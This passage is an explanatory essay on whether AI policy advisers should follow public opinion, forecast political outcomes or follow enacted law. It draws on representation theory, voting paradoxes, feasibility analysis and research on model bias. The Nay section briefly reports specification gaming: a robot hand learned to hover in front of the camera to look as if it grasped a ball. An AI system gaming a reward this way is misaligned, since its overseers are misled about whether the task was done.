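# Should AI policy advisers represent public opinion, likely outcomes or enacted law?

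## What an AI policy adviser does and what it could represent

An AI policy adviser is a language model that a government uses to summarise public input, assess options, recommend a policy or draft one. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It builds its answers by repeating that prediction. At least seven US federal agencies already report using AI tools on public comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026).

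An official could want an AI policy adviser's output to match what people say they want, what the political process is likely to adopt, or what the law already provides. These often differ, and when they do, the advice depends on which standard someone chooses.

### Four tasks

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) divides policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. These stages follow the order in which an office does the work, but dividing the work by what would make the output wrong is more useful for working out what an adviser represents.

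An adviser that represents public opinion makes an error when it reports that people want something they don't. The standard American example of gathering public opinion is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and answers the significant ones. A British example is PlanAI, a tool for consultations on local development plans. The London borough of Greenwich had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and three months to process them and revise its plan. In the post *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), MHCLG Digital, the UK housing ministry's digital team, states that the tool doesn't give advice, make recommendations or weight views.

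That restraint is harder to keep than it sounds. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, whose work appears in Leam (2026), *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, used several methods to find themes in 63 United Nations documents. A script that sent each document separately to a model produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine using criteria they had to write themselves. Whoever writes such criteria decides which themes remain. If a housing consultation produces "rents are too high" and "landlords are leaving the market", and a script merges both into "concerns about housing", the summary omits the disagreement even though nobody has weighted the responses.

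An AI policy adviser could forecast what a government will adopt, and the forecast would be wrong if the government did something else. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) lists several attempts to predict legislators' recorded votes with language models, including a simulation of the European Parliament that scored 0.793 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Forecasting an outcome doesn't mean endorsing it, so an adviser can predict that a bill will fail and still consider it excellent.

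Recommending an option is different, because no single fact makes a recommendation wrong. One has to know what the recommendation was for.

A model that drafts a regulation makes small recommendations when it fills in details it wasn't given, though the work looks clerical. A rule contains thresholds, exemptions and deadlines, and the person who orders a draft rarely specifies them all. Some officials expect models to do most of the drafting. ProPublica reported that a presenter at the US Department of Transportation told staff that Google's Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations.

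The tasks also run together in use. An official who reads "unlikely to pass" may well take it as advice to drop the idea.

### Three targets and a rent cap

A target is whatever the makers or users of an adviser want its output to match. Three candidates matter here:

- **Stated preferences** are what people say they want in surveys, consultations or votes on a question.
- **Elite-weighted outcomes** are what the political process adopts, in so far as affluent people, organised interests and officials count for more than others. (Researchers dispute how far they do.)
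- **Enacted law** is the body of statutes and regulations in force, taken as a record of collective decisions.

An invented example shows how advice differs depending on whether the adviser represents public opinion, likely outcomes or enacted law. Suppose a city council is considering a limit of 3% a year on rent increases. A good survey finds that 62% of households favour the cap, including 70% of those in the lower four-fifths of the income scale and 30% of those in the top fifth. The landlords' association and the builders' federation oppose it. A state statute forbids cities to limit private rents. An official asks the adviser whether the council should adopt the cap.

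If the target is stated preferences, the answer is yes, by 62 to 38.

If the target is elite-weighted outcomes, the answer depends on how unequal the weights are. Suppose each household in the top fifth counts *k* times as much as each household outside it. Weighted support for the cap is then (0.8 × 70 + 0.2*k* × 30) / (0.8 + 0.2*k*) per cent. This equals the survey's 62% at *k* = 1 and falls to 50% at *k* = 4. Above that, the cap loses even without lobbying by landlords and builders. An adviser with this target will advise against the cap or suggest something its opponents would accept.

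An adviser that represents enacted law would answer no, because the council lacks the power. A more ambitious reading is that the people of the state have already settled the matter through their legislature, and that the statute is better evidence of their considered view than a survey.

All three advisers could have the same facts. A competent adviser that follows stated preferences would still mention the statute, but would treat it as an obstacle and recommend that the council ask the state to lift the ban, because residents want the cap. An adviser that follows enacted law would treat the statute as decisive. The difference would be clearer in the rules they drafted. The adviser that follows stated preferences would write the cap together with a request to the state legislature, the one that follows likely outcomes would write a milder rule on notice before rent increases, and the one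 that follows enacted law would write whatever the city's existing powers allow.

In this case, the answer is "no" for both likely outcomes and enacted law, but for unrelated reasons. If the state repealed its ban, the law would no longer prevent a rent cap, but the landlords would be just as influential as before. A test made up of cases like this one couldn't distinguish an adviser that represents likely outcomes from one that represents enacted law.

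Public opinion matters because people have a claim to a say over the rules they live under. Likely outcomes matter because advice to adopt a policy that cannot pass may be useless to the official who asked for it. Enacted law matters because it binds the council.

### Words for how well opinion and policy fit

Political scientists measure the fit between opinion and policy in two distinct ways. Responsiveness is how much a policy's chance of adoption rises as support for it rises. Congruence is whether the policy in force matches what a majority, or a given group, wants.

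*“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) gives an example in which the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but then change their minds and want $11. A perfectly responsive government raises the wage by a dollar to $12, which is a dollar more than citizens now want. A government that ignores the change keeps the wage at $11, as citizens now prefer.

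In studies of votes, responsiveness is usually the slope β in the regression *Y* = α + β*Y*\* + *e*, where *Y* is what the legislator did, *Y*\* is what constituents wanted and *e* is error. Congruence is 1 when the legislator's vote matches the district's majority and 0 when it doesn't. Matsusaka calculated both for 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum. Responsiveness was high, with each extra percentage point of public support associated with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. Yet only 66% of the votes were congruent, compared with the 50% expected from flipping a coin. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) found a wider gap between the two across 39 state policies. Policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority only half the time.

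An AI adviser can also respond to public opinion and still go against the majority. For example, an adviser that recommends adoption only when support passes 65% is responsive, because its recommendations move with opinion. But it goes against the majority on every proposal with support between 50% and 65%, including the rent cap.

### Words for whom a model speaks for

A representative can act as a delegate, who does what the people they represent say they want, or as a trustee, who uses their own judgement of what is good for those people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* traces the trustee view to Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his hard work.

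An adviser that follows stated preferences is a delegate, while a trustee uses its own judgement. Trusteeship doesn't match any of the three targets, since what the powerful want may be bad for everyone else, and a statute may be foolish. In a language model, the obvious source of a trustee's judgement is the model's default stance, the position it takes on a policy when nobody has told it whom to represent. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, measured default stances by giving models a proposal with no description of any voter and asking for a short rationale followed by a yes or no.

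Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a person or group with given characteristics, such as a retired nurse who rents in Ohio. A similar technique is to instruct a model to speak on behalf of a real person, as *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) does. The model must present a named person's perspective "rather than expressing your own independent opinions", must never attribute to that person a view they did not express, and cannot accept or reject proposals for them. These rules make the model roughly a delegate, though it may shift the position it argues for during the discussion if that suits the person's character.

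Prompts of this general kind do not always change a model's stance. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five prompting techniques, none of which assigned a role, on nine models and 24 issues. Some stances changed, but on many issues the models kept their original stance.

### How a target gets into a system

Strictly, a target is something that somebody intends. But even if a system's makers intended no target, its answers will be closer to one than to another. This can happen in at least five places.

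*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the text used to train three open model families and classified it by political leaning. Only about 5% of documents in the main training text leaned left or right. Every dataset had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated strongly with those of the models (0.88, where the maximum is 1). This is what one would expect if the text produced the models' answers, but the correlation covers only eight issues and doesn't show causation.

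After the main training, developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, often by having human raters compare answers. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models before and after this stage on invented disputes between countries, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. Six of the seven were close to neutral before this stage, and by the end of it the answers of six of the seven had moved in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no clear lean on China to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

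These two results are in tension, since Ceron and colleagues found political stances in most models before any later training. But the studies cover different subjects (domestic policy in one, international disputes in the other), and Bladon and Bent concede that their forced-choice questions may miss an existing lean. Seven labs are also a small sample. If each lab's direction were a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. Most likely, both stages matter, and their relative influence varies by topic.

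A tester can mistake a model's political lean for one of the three targets. A model with a left-wing default would probably recommend the rent cap, which 62% of the city's residents favour, and a careless tester would conclude that the model represents public opinion.

An official can instruct an AI adviser to represent public opinion, likely outcomes or enacted law, but the wording of a request can also affect the advice in ways the official didn't intend. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in matched versions, for example with "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with published parameters and 4.2% for closed commercial ones. Telling the models that the user was liberal or conservative moved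 answers towards the user's side. A department that asks about "price controls on housing" may get different advice from one that asks about "rent stabilisation".

**Retrieved documents.** Many systems search a collection of documents and pass the relevant ones to the model with the question. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully a model follows this material, the more likely the material's stance is to carry over into the answer. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) describes models reversing an initial stance once the prompt contained arguments against it. The adviser therefore drifts towards stated preferences if the collection is filled with survey reports, and towards enacted law if it is filled with statutes. If the collection is an archive of past submissions, and trade associations wrote most of the long ones, the adviser will lean towards organised interests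 even though every document is accurate.

The tests used to score a model influence what it represents, because developers improve what they measure and buyers choose by scores. A ministry that buys the highest-scoring model also accepts the test's definition of a right answer, whether or not anyone discussed it. Fulay and colleagues observe that most tests of models as representatives take people's expressed preferences as the right answer. Spangher and colleagues instead compare a model's feedback on proposed US rules with comments that people actually sent. Lucau and Voicu compare a model's reasons for 15 Romanian legislative proposals with the official memoranda that accompanied them, so a model scores well when it sounds like the lawmakers. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices about social budgets with existing European welfare states and expressly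 leaves public opinion aside.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

An adviser's accuracy is easy to confuse with its legitimacy. An adviser is accurate if its output matches its target, and legitimate if that target is the right one for the job.

Suppose a model forecasts a city council's votes correctly 95 times in 100. Even higher accuracy wouldn't show that the council should treat the forecasts as recommendations. If it did, it would be taking advice based on its own habits, including any deference to landlords. A council might also choose a suitable source of advice but measure it poorly. It might decide, for good reasons, to follow its residents, and then rely on a summary of comments from only the 600 people who had time to write in.

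That last case shows that the two kinds of dispute can overlap. Before anyone can check a summary against "what people want", somebody has to decide whether that means the people who responded or a representative sample of everyone, and that decision is partly about who ought to count. Still, most disputes about a piece of advice are mainly of one kind or the other, and it saves time to know which.

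In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) makes two kinds of complaint about a British government decision that involved no AI. In April 2022 the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources defended the order by saying that soft language had damaged public confidence in the justice system. Gilbert looked for polling on what the public thought prisoners should be called and found none. The first complaint is therefore about accuracy, since ministers appealed to public opinion without knowing what it was. The second is that nobody weighed sixty years of research on how labels affect the way people treat former offenders. A poll showing that 80% of the public disliked the word "residents" would have answered the first complaint but not the second.

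## Political theory on following opinion, using judgement and predicting what can pass

Political theorists have argued for centuries about whether a representative who knows what the public wants should act on it. More recently, policy analysts have asked how an adviser should take into account whether a proposal can pass.

### Why follow what people say

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl starts from the premises that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration and that each adult is the best judge of their own interests unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary. He concludes that nobody has a standing right to decide for the rest, and that the adults who live under a rule should have an equal say in making it. In the rent-cap example, this means setting *k* to 1, so that a household in the top fifth counts no more than any other.

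But Dahl also requires that citizens have a real chance to work out what they want and that they control which questions come up for decision. Polls guarantee neither, since the pollster chooses the questions and respondents may spend ten seconds on each. Dahl's demand for equal votes also applies to the stage at which a decision becomes final, so a right to an equal vote on a rent cap doesn't obviously include a right to have the council obey a survey.

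A more modest argument for the delegate view is that representatives who use their own judgement may judge badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the view with James Madison, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". In the same essay, though, Madison hoped that elected representatives would refine the public's views, which is at odds with the delegate view. His warning still applies to language models. A department that lets a model use its own judgement relies on a default stance that nobody voted for. If that stance is bad, instructing the model to stick to what people said limits the damage.

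### Burke's case for judgement

Bristol elected Henry Cruger and Edmund Burke to Parliament in 1774. Cruger told the voters that he favoured binding instructions from constituents. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, delivered to the same crowd.

Burke accepted that constituents' wishes should have great weight with a representative, who should always put their interest before his own. He also accepted that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail. But he thought making law was a matter of reasoning, and he objected that instructions from voters settle the answer before anyone has heard the arguments. He asked "what sort of reason is that, in which the determination precedes the discussion", and pointed out that the people deciding may be three hundred miles from the people hearing the arguments. He also held that Parliament serves the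 whole nation, so a member shouldn't promote a local interest or a hasty local opinion that is plainly against the general good.

The three hundred miles no longer matter, since anyone in Bristol can read a parliamentary debate the same day. Attention is still scarce, though. A model can read all 3,000 comments on a local plan and the housing research they refer to, and almost no resident will. On this point Burke's argument favours letting the adviser judge. (It also favours enacted law over polls, in so far as legislators really did debate the law before they passed it.)

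The argument is weaker on how a trustee finds out what is good for people. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), sets Burke's view beside two of his other beliefs. He thought a well-ordered society has a "natural aristocracy" and that most people cannot govern themselves without its guidance. He also thought that interests such as trade are broad enough for one town's members to represent another town. Birmingham elected nobody, but Burke considered it represented because Bristol, also a trading city, sent members. Without those beliefs, a trustee is just putting one person's opinion above other people's. An AI adviser that never asks local tenants what they need, and infers it from data about tenants elsewhere, treats them as Burke treated Birmingham.

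Burke's voters had a remedy when he went against their wishes on Irish trade. By 1780 they were so unhappy with him that he withdrew from the contest. The remedy was limited, because his patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat. Residents can't vote out a language model. They can only punish the politicians who rely on it, provided they know that it shaped the decision.

Pitkin's own position lies between the delegate and the trustee. A representative must use independent judgement to act in people's interest, but in a way that they don't normally object to. When people's interest and wishes conflict, the representative owes them an explanation. Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, calls one-way explanation narrative accountability and gives the opinions of the US Supreme Court as an example. An AI adviser could meet this standard better than it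 could meet Burke's. If it recommends against a rent cap that 62% of households want, it can say so and give reasons that those households can check. Those reasons would have to be the ones that actually produced the recommendation, which a fluent explanation doesn't prove.

Pitkin also saw political representation as a property of a whole system, with its elections, parties and press, more than of any one person's conduct. If she is right, expecting a single adviser to be representative may be a mistake. A ministry could use one model to report public opinion and another to criticise it.

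The choice between delegate and trustee, which Fulay and colleagues gave to language models, also combines several choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Andrew Rehfeld (2009) separates whose good a representative aims at, whose judgement they rely on, and how far the threat of punishment influences them. These can vary independently. A council's adviser might aim at the good of the whole city while relying entirely on residents' judgement of what that good is. A model doesn't stand for election, but its developer may worry that the government department will cancel the contract.

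### Whether there is an opinion to follow

Burke and Cruger both assumed that constituents have opinions. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), doubted that most of them do on most issues. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Typically, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed coins. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on the question and the rest answered more or less at random.

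If a share *s* of people have fixed views and everyone else tosses a coin each time, the share giving the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. This equals 13 in 20 when *s* is 0.3, so the minority with fixed views could be as small as 30%.

Other researchers interpreted the instability more charitably. Christopher Achen (1975) blamed vague questions, which people with real attitudes may answer differently on different days. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) proposed that people hold many considerations for and against a policy and answer from whichever ones come to mind. If Converse is right, an AI policy adviser should warn the official that most respondents have no view. If Achen is right, it should combine answers to several questions on the same subject. If Zaller and Feldman are right, someone who says yes on Monday and no on Friday is sincere both times, and a good summary would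 describe the considerations on each side.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave the best-known defence of polls in *The Rational Public* (1992). They looked at more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once, and found no significant change in collective opinion on over half of them. Their explanation is that random answers cancel out. Suppose 30% of people have a view, 70% of those people favour a policy, and everyone else tosses a coin. The poll will show about 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56% in favour, both this year and next, and the majority will be on the same side as most people who have a view.

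This is a good reply to the charge that polls are noise, but the reported percentage is still misleading. Of every 100 respondents, 21 favour the policy and 35 chose it by coin toss. An official who reads that 56% of residents want the policy is seeing a diluted measure of what three residents in ten think. People with firm political views also tend to be better educated than those without, so some people's interests may count for more even when every answer is counted equally.

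Errors also do not cancel if they all go the same way. In American surveys, large majorities favour spending less on "welfare" and more on "the poor". An adviser that saw only one of these questions would report a clear public preference, opposite to the one it would report from the other question.

Achen returned to the subject with Larry Bartels in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) and reached a gloomier conclusion. They argue that most voters know little about policy, choose a party largely through social identity and then adopt many of its positions. If so, an adviser that reports public opinion to a minister may be reporting positions that voters took from the minister's own party. Achen and Bartels also argue that voters punish governments for events beyond their control. Their most famous example is a fall in Woodrow Wilson's vote in New Jersey beach towns in 1916 after a series of shark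 attacks. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) looked at many more attacks and found no good evidence that they affect presidential elections.

Some evidence also contradicts the claim that opinion merely follows leaders. Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), found that in several areas public support for more spending falls after governments spend more. If opinion merely followed leaders, support would rise. In any case, ignorance among voters doesn't show that a trustee would do better. Achen and Bartels think that well-informed people are often the most partisan, so a language model's extensive knowledge doesn't guarantee impartial judgement.

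James Fishkin proposes informing people before measuring their opinions. In his deliberative polls, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers again. In a series of these polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Dahl's requirement that people have a chance to work out what they want favours using the 84% figure. But most customers had not spent a weekend studying energy policy, and they would be billed too. An adviser should report both figures and explain that one was measured before deliberation and the other after.

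In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John Nelson suggests looking to people's values, which change more slowly than their opinions on particular policies. He cites Barry Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, in which over 90% supported freedom of speech and physical safety, and over 80% supported economic opportunity and access to health care. Nelson acknowledges that people who share a value disagree about what it requires. A landlord and a tenant can both believe in economic opportunity and still disagree about the rent cap. He therefore wants citizens to deliberate, as Fishkin does.

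### When majorities do not add up

Even if everyone had firm and well-informed views, an adviser could report them accurately and still mislead. Suppose that parties L and R disagree on three issues and that five voters hold these views:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues on which the voter agrees with L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | L | L | 2 |
| 2 | L | R | L | 2 |
| 3 | L | L | R | 2 |
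| 4 | R | R | R | 0 |
| 5 | R | R | R | 0 |

R's position wins every issue by 3 to 2. Yet voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with L on most issues, so L would win the election by 3 to 2 if everyone voted for the party closer to their views. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox.

An adviser that reports issue polls one at a time would correctly tell the official that a majority backs R on each of the three issues. The official would probably then infer, wrongly, that a majority wants R's programme.

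More polls of the same kind wouldn't help. If three voters held RRR and two held LLL, every poll would again come out 3 to 2 for R, but this time a majority would support R's whole programme. To distinguish the two electorates, the adviser has to know how each person answered across all the issues. Consultations often contain this information, because one respondent may comment on several policies, but it is lost when a summary sorts the comments by theme.

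If each voter cares equally about the three issues, every programme loses a majority vote to some other programme, so knowing all five voters' views doesn't identify a winner. Any programme containing an L loses to the same programme with that L changed to R, because three of the five voters prefer R on that issue. RRR contains no L, but it loses to LLL. The adviser could instead look for a programme that gives as many voters as possible most of what they want. RRL does this for four of the five, but gives voter 3 nothing. Whether RRL is better than RRR is a question of fairness, which the adviser can't settle from the polls.

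The same problem arises with budgets. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. Group A wants more spending and lower taxes, and accepts a deficit. Group B wants more spending and a balanced budget, and accepts higher taxes. Group C wants lower taxes and a balanced budget, and accepts spending cuts. In separate polls, two thirds of people will support more spending, two thirds lower taxes and two thirds a balanced budget. If the budget starts balanced and there's no windfall, no government can deliver all three. E-International Relations' *Political Feasibility* illustrates this kind of limit with someone who can go to the cinema or stay at home at 8pm, but can't do both.

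Every citizen in the example has a plan that adds up, but an adviser who reported these polls one at a time would make the public look childish. The three majority opinions contradict each other only if "the public" is treated as a single person who holds them all.

The adviser could address this by asking each group what it would give up, since support for more spending often falls in surveys when respondents are told how it would be paid for. Suppose group A prefers a deficit, then higher taxes, then spending cuts. B prefers taxes, then cuts, then a deficit, and C prefers cuts, then a deficit, then taxes. Two of the three groups then prefer a deficit to taxes, two prefer taxes to cuts, and two prefer cuts to a deficit, so no option beats both of the others. If C still ranked cuts first but preferred taxes to a deficit, taxes would beat both alternatives and the adviser would have a clear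 result to report.

The circular case is Condorcet's paradox (1785). Majone (1974), in *The Role of Constraints in Policy Analysis*, uses it to introduce Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions in every possible case. Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), replies that circular preferences are rare in practice. That is somewhat reassuring for an adviser that collects whole rankings, but not for one that reports separate polls, since it couldn't tell whether the preferences were circular. Somebody also has to decide which questions to combine and how, so even an adviser that follows stated preferences depends on somebody's judgement.

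### Advice about what can pass

An official who has settled on a policy still needs to know whether it can pass. Meltsner (1972), in *Political feasibility and policy analysis*, urged analysts to study this as methodically as they study costs, by listing the people involved, what they want and believe, what resources they have and where decisions will be made. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, had already proposed giving each option a probability, estimated by the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes forecasts over several rounds. A language model that forecasts votes applies the same idea at lower cost.

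The case for such advice is partly practical, since a council that spends months on a doomed rent cap may lose the time it needed to pass a weaker tenant protection. Majone adds that nothing in an economist's training entitles them to choose a society's goals, and that experts are useful when they point out constraints the decision-maker would otherwise have missed. This looks like an attractively modest job for an AI adviser, with the official choosing the goal and the model explaining the obstacles to it.

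Majone shows that if one person chooses the goal and another chooses the constraints, the second can make the first one's power "largely illusory". A mayor might ask for the option that does most for affordable housing. If the adviser assumes that the city can't limit rents, raise taxes or build on open land, the mayor may have only one option left, and the adviser will have chosen it.

Majone (1975) proposes a remedy in a later paper, *On the notion of political feasibility*. He argues that an analyst who calls a policy politically infeasible should always be ready to name the constraint responsible. He identifies three groups of constraints: limited political resources, limits on who may gain or lose, and the institutional framework. For the rent cap, "infeasible" might mean that the mayor is two votes short, that the council won't impose losses on landlords without compensation, or that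 state law forbids the measure. The mayor could respond by looking for allies, offering compensation or lobbying the state. Telling her only that the cap won't pass doesn't help her choose among these responses, and mostly encourages her to give up.

The UK's Civil Service Code requires officials to serve governments of any party equally well, to set out the options and facts accurately and not to "ignore inconvenient facts". A likely defeat in Parliament is an inconvenient fact, so impartiality doesn't justify leaving it out. But an official who removes an option because it would probably lose has made a decision that belongs to the minister. Special advisers, whom ministers appoint personally and who don't have to be impartial, handle much of the party-political side of advice. An AI adviser that combines cost, legality and the mood of the governing party in one ranked list removes that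 division of labour.

Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* notes that early writers on policy analysis saw advice as close to a conversation between two people. In a conversation, a minister can ask who would block the bill and how the adviser knows, whereas a score in a briefing pack gives her less to question.

### When forecasts take power as given

The main objection to feasibility advice is that it treats existing inequalities of influence as facts about what is possible. *Designing Politically Feasible Solutions* describes how analysts normally take as given the rules, what each actor wants and how political resources are distributed, and then ask what a solution needs in order to be adopted. Skodvin (2007), in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, likewise lists the distribution of power among the constraints on policy. In the rent-cap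 example, this means using the current value of *k*. If *k* is above 4, the adviser reports that the cap will fail, and calling it "infeasible" hides the extra weight of rich households.

*The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set* observes that economists tend to treat feasibility as overriding other considerations, although the analyst has chosen what to hold fixed. An official can more easily argue with a recommendation that openly favours landlords than with one justified by the claim that the alternative is impossible.

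Defenders of feasibility advice reasonably answer that people who want to change the distribution of power need an accurate description of it more than anyone. Skodvin's own examples support them. She quotes James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's observation that a small, concentrated pressure group can outweigh a much larger majority whose members each have little at stake. A reformer who knows this can try to organise the majority or compensate the group. An adviser also can't predict an industry's influence from its economic importance alone. When Norway taxed carbon dioxide, energy-intensive industries on the mainland won an exemption, while the offshore petroleum sector, which matters far more to the economy, paid a rising tax through the 1990s.

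An adviser should decide which political constraints to treat as fixed based on the time available. If a mayor is preparing for a council vote next Tuesday, the adviser can take the council's membership and the strength of the landlords' association as given. Both could change over a ten-year housing plan, so an adviser that treats them as fixed there is making a political choice for the mayor.

The defence is weaker against a further complaint, that a forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose that bills of a certain kind have a 60% chance of passing if the mayor campaigns for them and a 10% chance if she doesn't, and that she campaigns only when her adviser gives a bill at least a 50% chance. If the adviser says 60%, she campaigns and about 60% of the bills pass, but if it says 10%, she doesn't campaign and about 10% pass. Both forecasts are accurate, so a test of accuracy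 would give the two advisers the same score, even though over a hundred bills one would leave the city with about sixty new laws and the other with about ten.

Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood (2007) define something as feasible when the people concerned would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if they tried. By this definition, the mayor's bills are feasible, regardless of the pessimistic adviser's record. A better adviser would give her both probabilities, 60% with a campaign and 10% without, and let her decide whether the campaign is worthwhile.

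The 60% is the harder number to estimate. Records of past votes cover bills that somebody thought worth fighting for. If mayors drop a proposal as soon as they read the forecast, there is no campaign and usually no vote, so a model trained on those records would have little evidence of what a campaign could have achieved.

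## Legal scholarship on enacted law as a record of public values

John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, argues that public law is the most legitimate record available of what a society values. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy* (2022), Nay and Daily estimate that the US federal government alone produces about a million pages of bills and regulations a year. Nay writes about AI systems in general rather than AI policy advisers, but his work contains a detailed case for enacted law as a target.

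### Why a statute might be better evidence than a poll

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) starts from the problem that nobody can write down in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation. Developers therefore train an AI system on a limited set of examples and a simplified measure of success, and the system may satisfy the measure without doing what they wanted. In one experiment, people rewarded a robot hand when it seemed, on camera, to be grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the camera and the ball. Even simple rules leave gaps. When 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce speed limits, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets from the same driving data.

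Legislators also can't foresee every case to which a law will apply, so they mix precise rules ("do not drive more than 60 miles per hour") with standards ("drive reasonably"), and courts work out what the standards mean as cases arise. Nay argues that democracies have spent centuries refining this way of stating what people want.

Nay's argument then depends on accountability. He borrows the legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea that legislation is "a handy aggregation of the polling data" that legislators relied on, weighted by how much they trusted each poll. Legislators have reason to choose the weights carefully because they can lose their seats if they defy or misjudge public opinion. Nay adds that pollsters ask only about mainstream issues, neglect local ones and get different answers depending on wording, such as "welfare" versus "the poor".

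Statutes also record trade-offs that pollsters seldom ask about. A ban on using a phone while driving implies that legislators thought the danger outweighed the convenience. People can contest and change the law, too. Legislatures amend it, courts settle disputes about its meaning, and citizens can complain to their elected representatives. If developers built a moral theory into a model instead, people who disagreed with the theory would have no comparable way to revise it.

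The comparison with polling has some weaknesses. Legislators vote yes or no, so a statute shows at most that they thought support was high enough. It doesn't distinguish a policy that 51% of people wanted from one that 90% wanted. Legislators also vote on whole bills, so a clause may be there because of a bargain over something else. Matsusaka compared legislators' votes with referendum results and found that the fear of losing a seat doesn't keep them very close to public opinion.

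Nay accepts that law aggregates people's preferences imperfectly. He argues that surveys, paid raters and developers' own beliefs are worse because none of them has an authoritative procedure for combining many people's views into one decision.

### How a model would learn from legal text

Nay expects a model to learn from statutes what legislatures value, from regulations how specialists judge risk, and from court decisions how general words apply to particular facts.

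The simplest method is to train a model on legal text as developers train any language model. Nay also suggests that lawyers, of whom the US has more than 1.3 million, could rate models' legal reasoning. A more structured approach converts court opinions into examples that each contain a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. Nay built a system that did this with a case about M&T Bank's employee retirement plan. It recorded the court's view as "unsure" for the bank's choice of members for the plan's committee, and as "negative" for its decision to add six expensive, poorly performing funds from a company it had bought. A model might learn from many such examples what loyalty to a client requires in circumstances that no statute describes. Researchers could then compare its answers with rulings it hadn't seen.

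A model with this training could help an official predict how courts would read a draft. It would help less in choosing a policy, because the M&T example shows how a court viewed a bank's conduct under pension law, not whether pension law is good.

In Nay and Daily's terms, a model comprehends policy if it does well enough on new examples of the task it trained on, and understands policy if it can apply what it learned to different tasks with little extra training. For instance, a model that had seen only older law might read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for the first time and correctly judge whether a company's privacy policy complied.

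Nay and Daily say their system achieved only comprehension. It predicted which bills in Congress would affect each listed US company, and whether for better or worse. They used the predictions to build one share portfolio expected to gain from Republican policies and another expected to gain from Democratic ones. The Republican portfolio did better around the 2016 election and the Democratic one did better in 2020, matching the winning party each time. Luck alone would produce two matches out of two a quarter of the time. The result also concerns how bills affect share prices, which is very different from what citizens value.

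*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's general-purpose models could tell if a bill might matter to a company, given a summary of the bill and the company's description of its business. GPT-3.5 was right on 75.1% of 485 bill-company pairs. Always answering "no" would have scored 70.9%, so the model got only about 20 more pairs right than this baseline. The previous version of the model scored 52.2%. Both models are long out of date, and Nay put more weight on the improvement between them than on either score. An adviser needs to know whom a bill affects, but the paper didn't test whether a model can infer public values from law.

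### Old laws and missing laws

A model that learned everything in the statute book would learn many provisions that hardly anybody now supports, because laws stay in force until someone repeals them. New York's statutes still require a state education board to report on action against "subversive" teachers, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape*. The Supreme Court found the measure unconstitutional in 1967.

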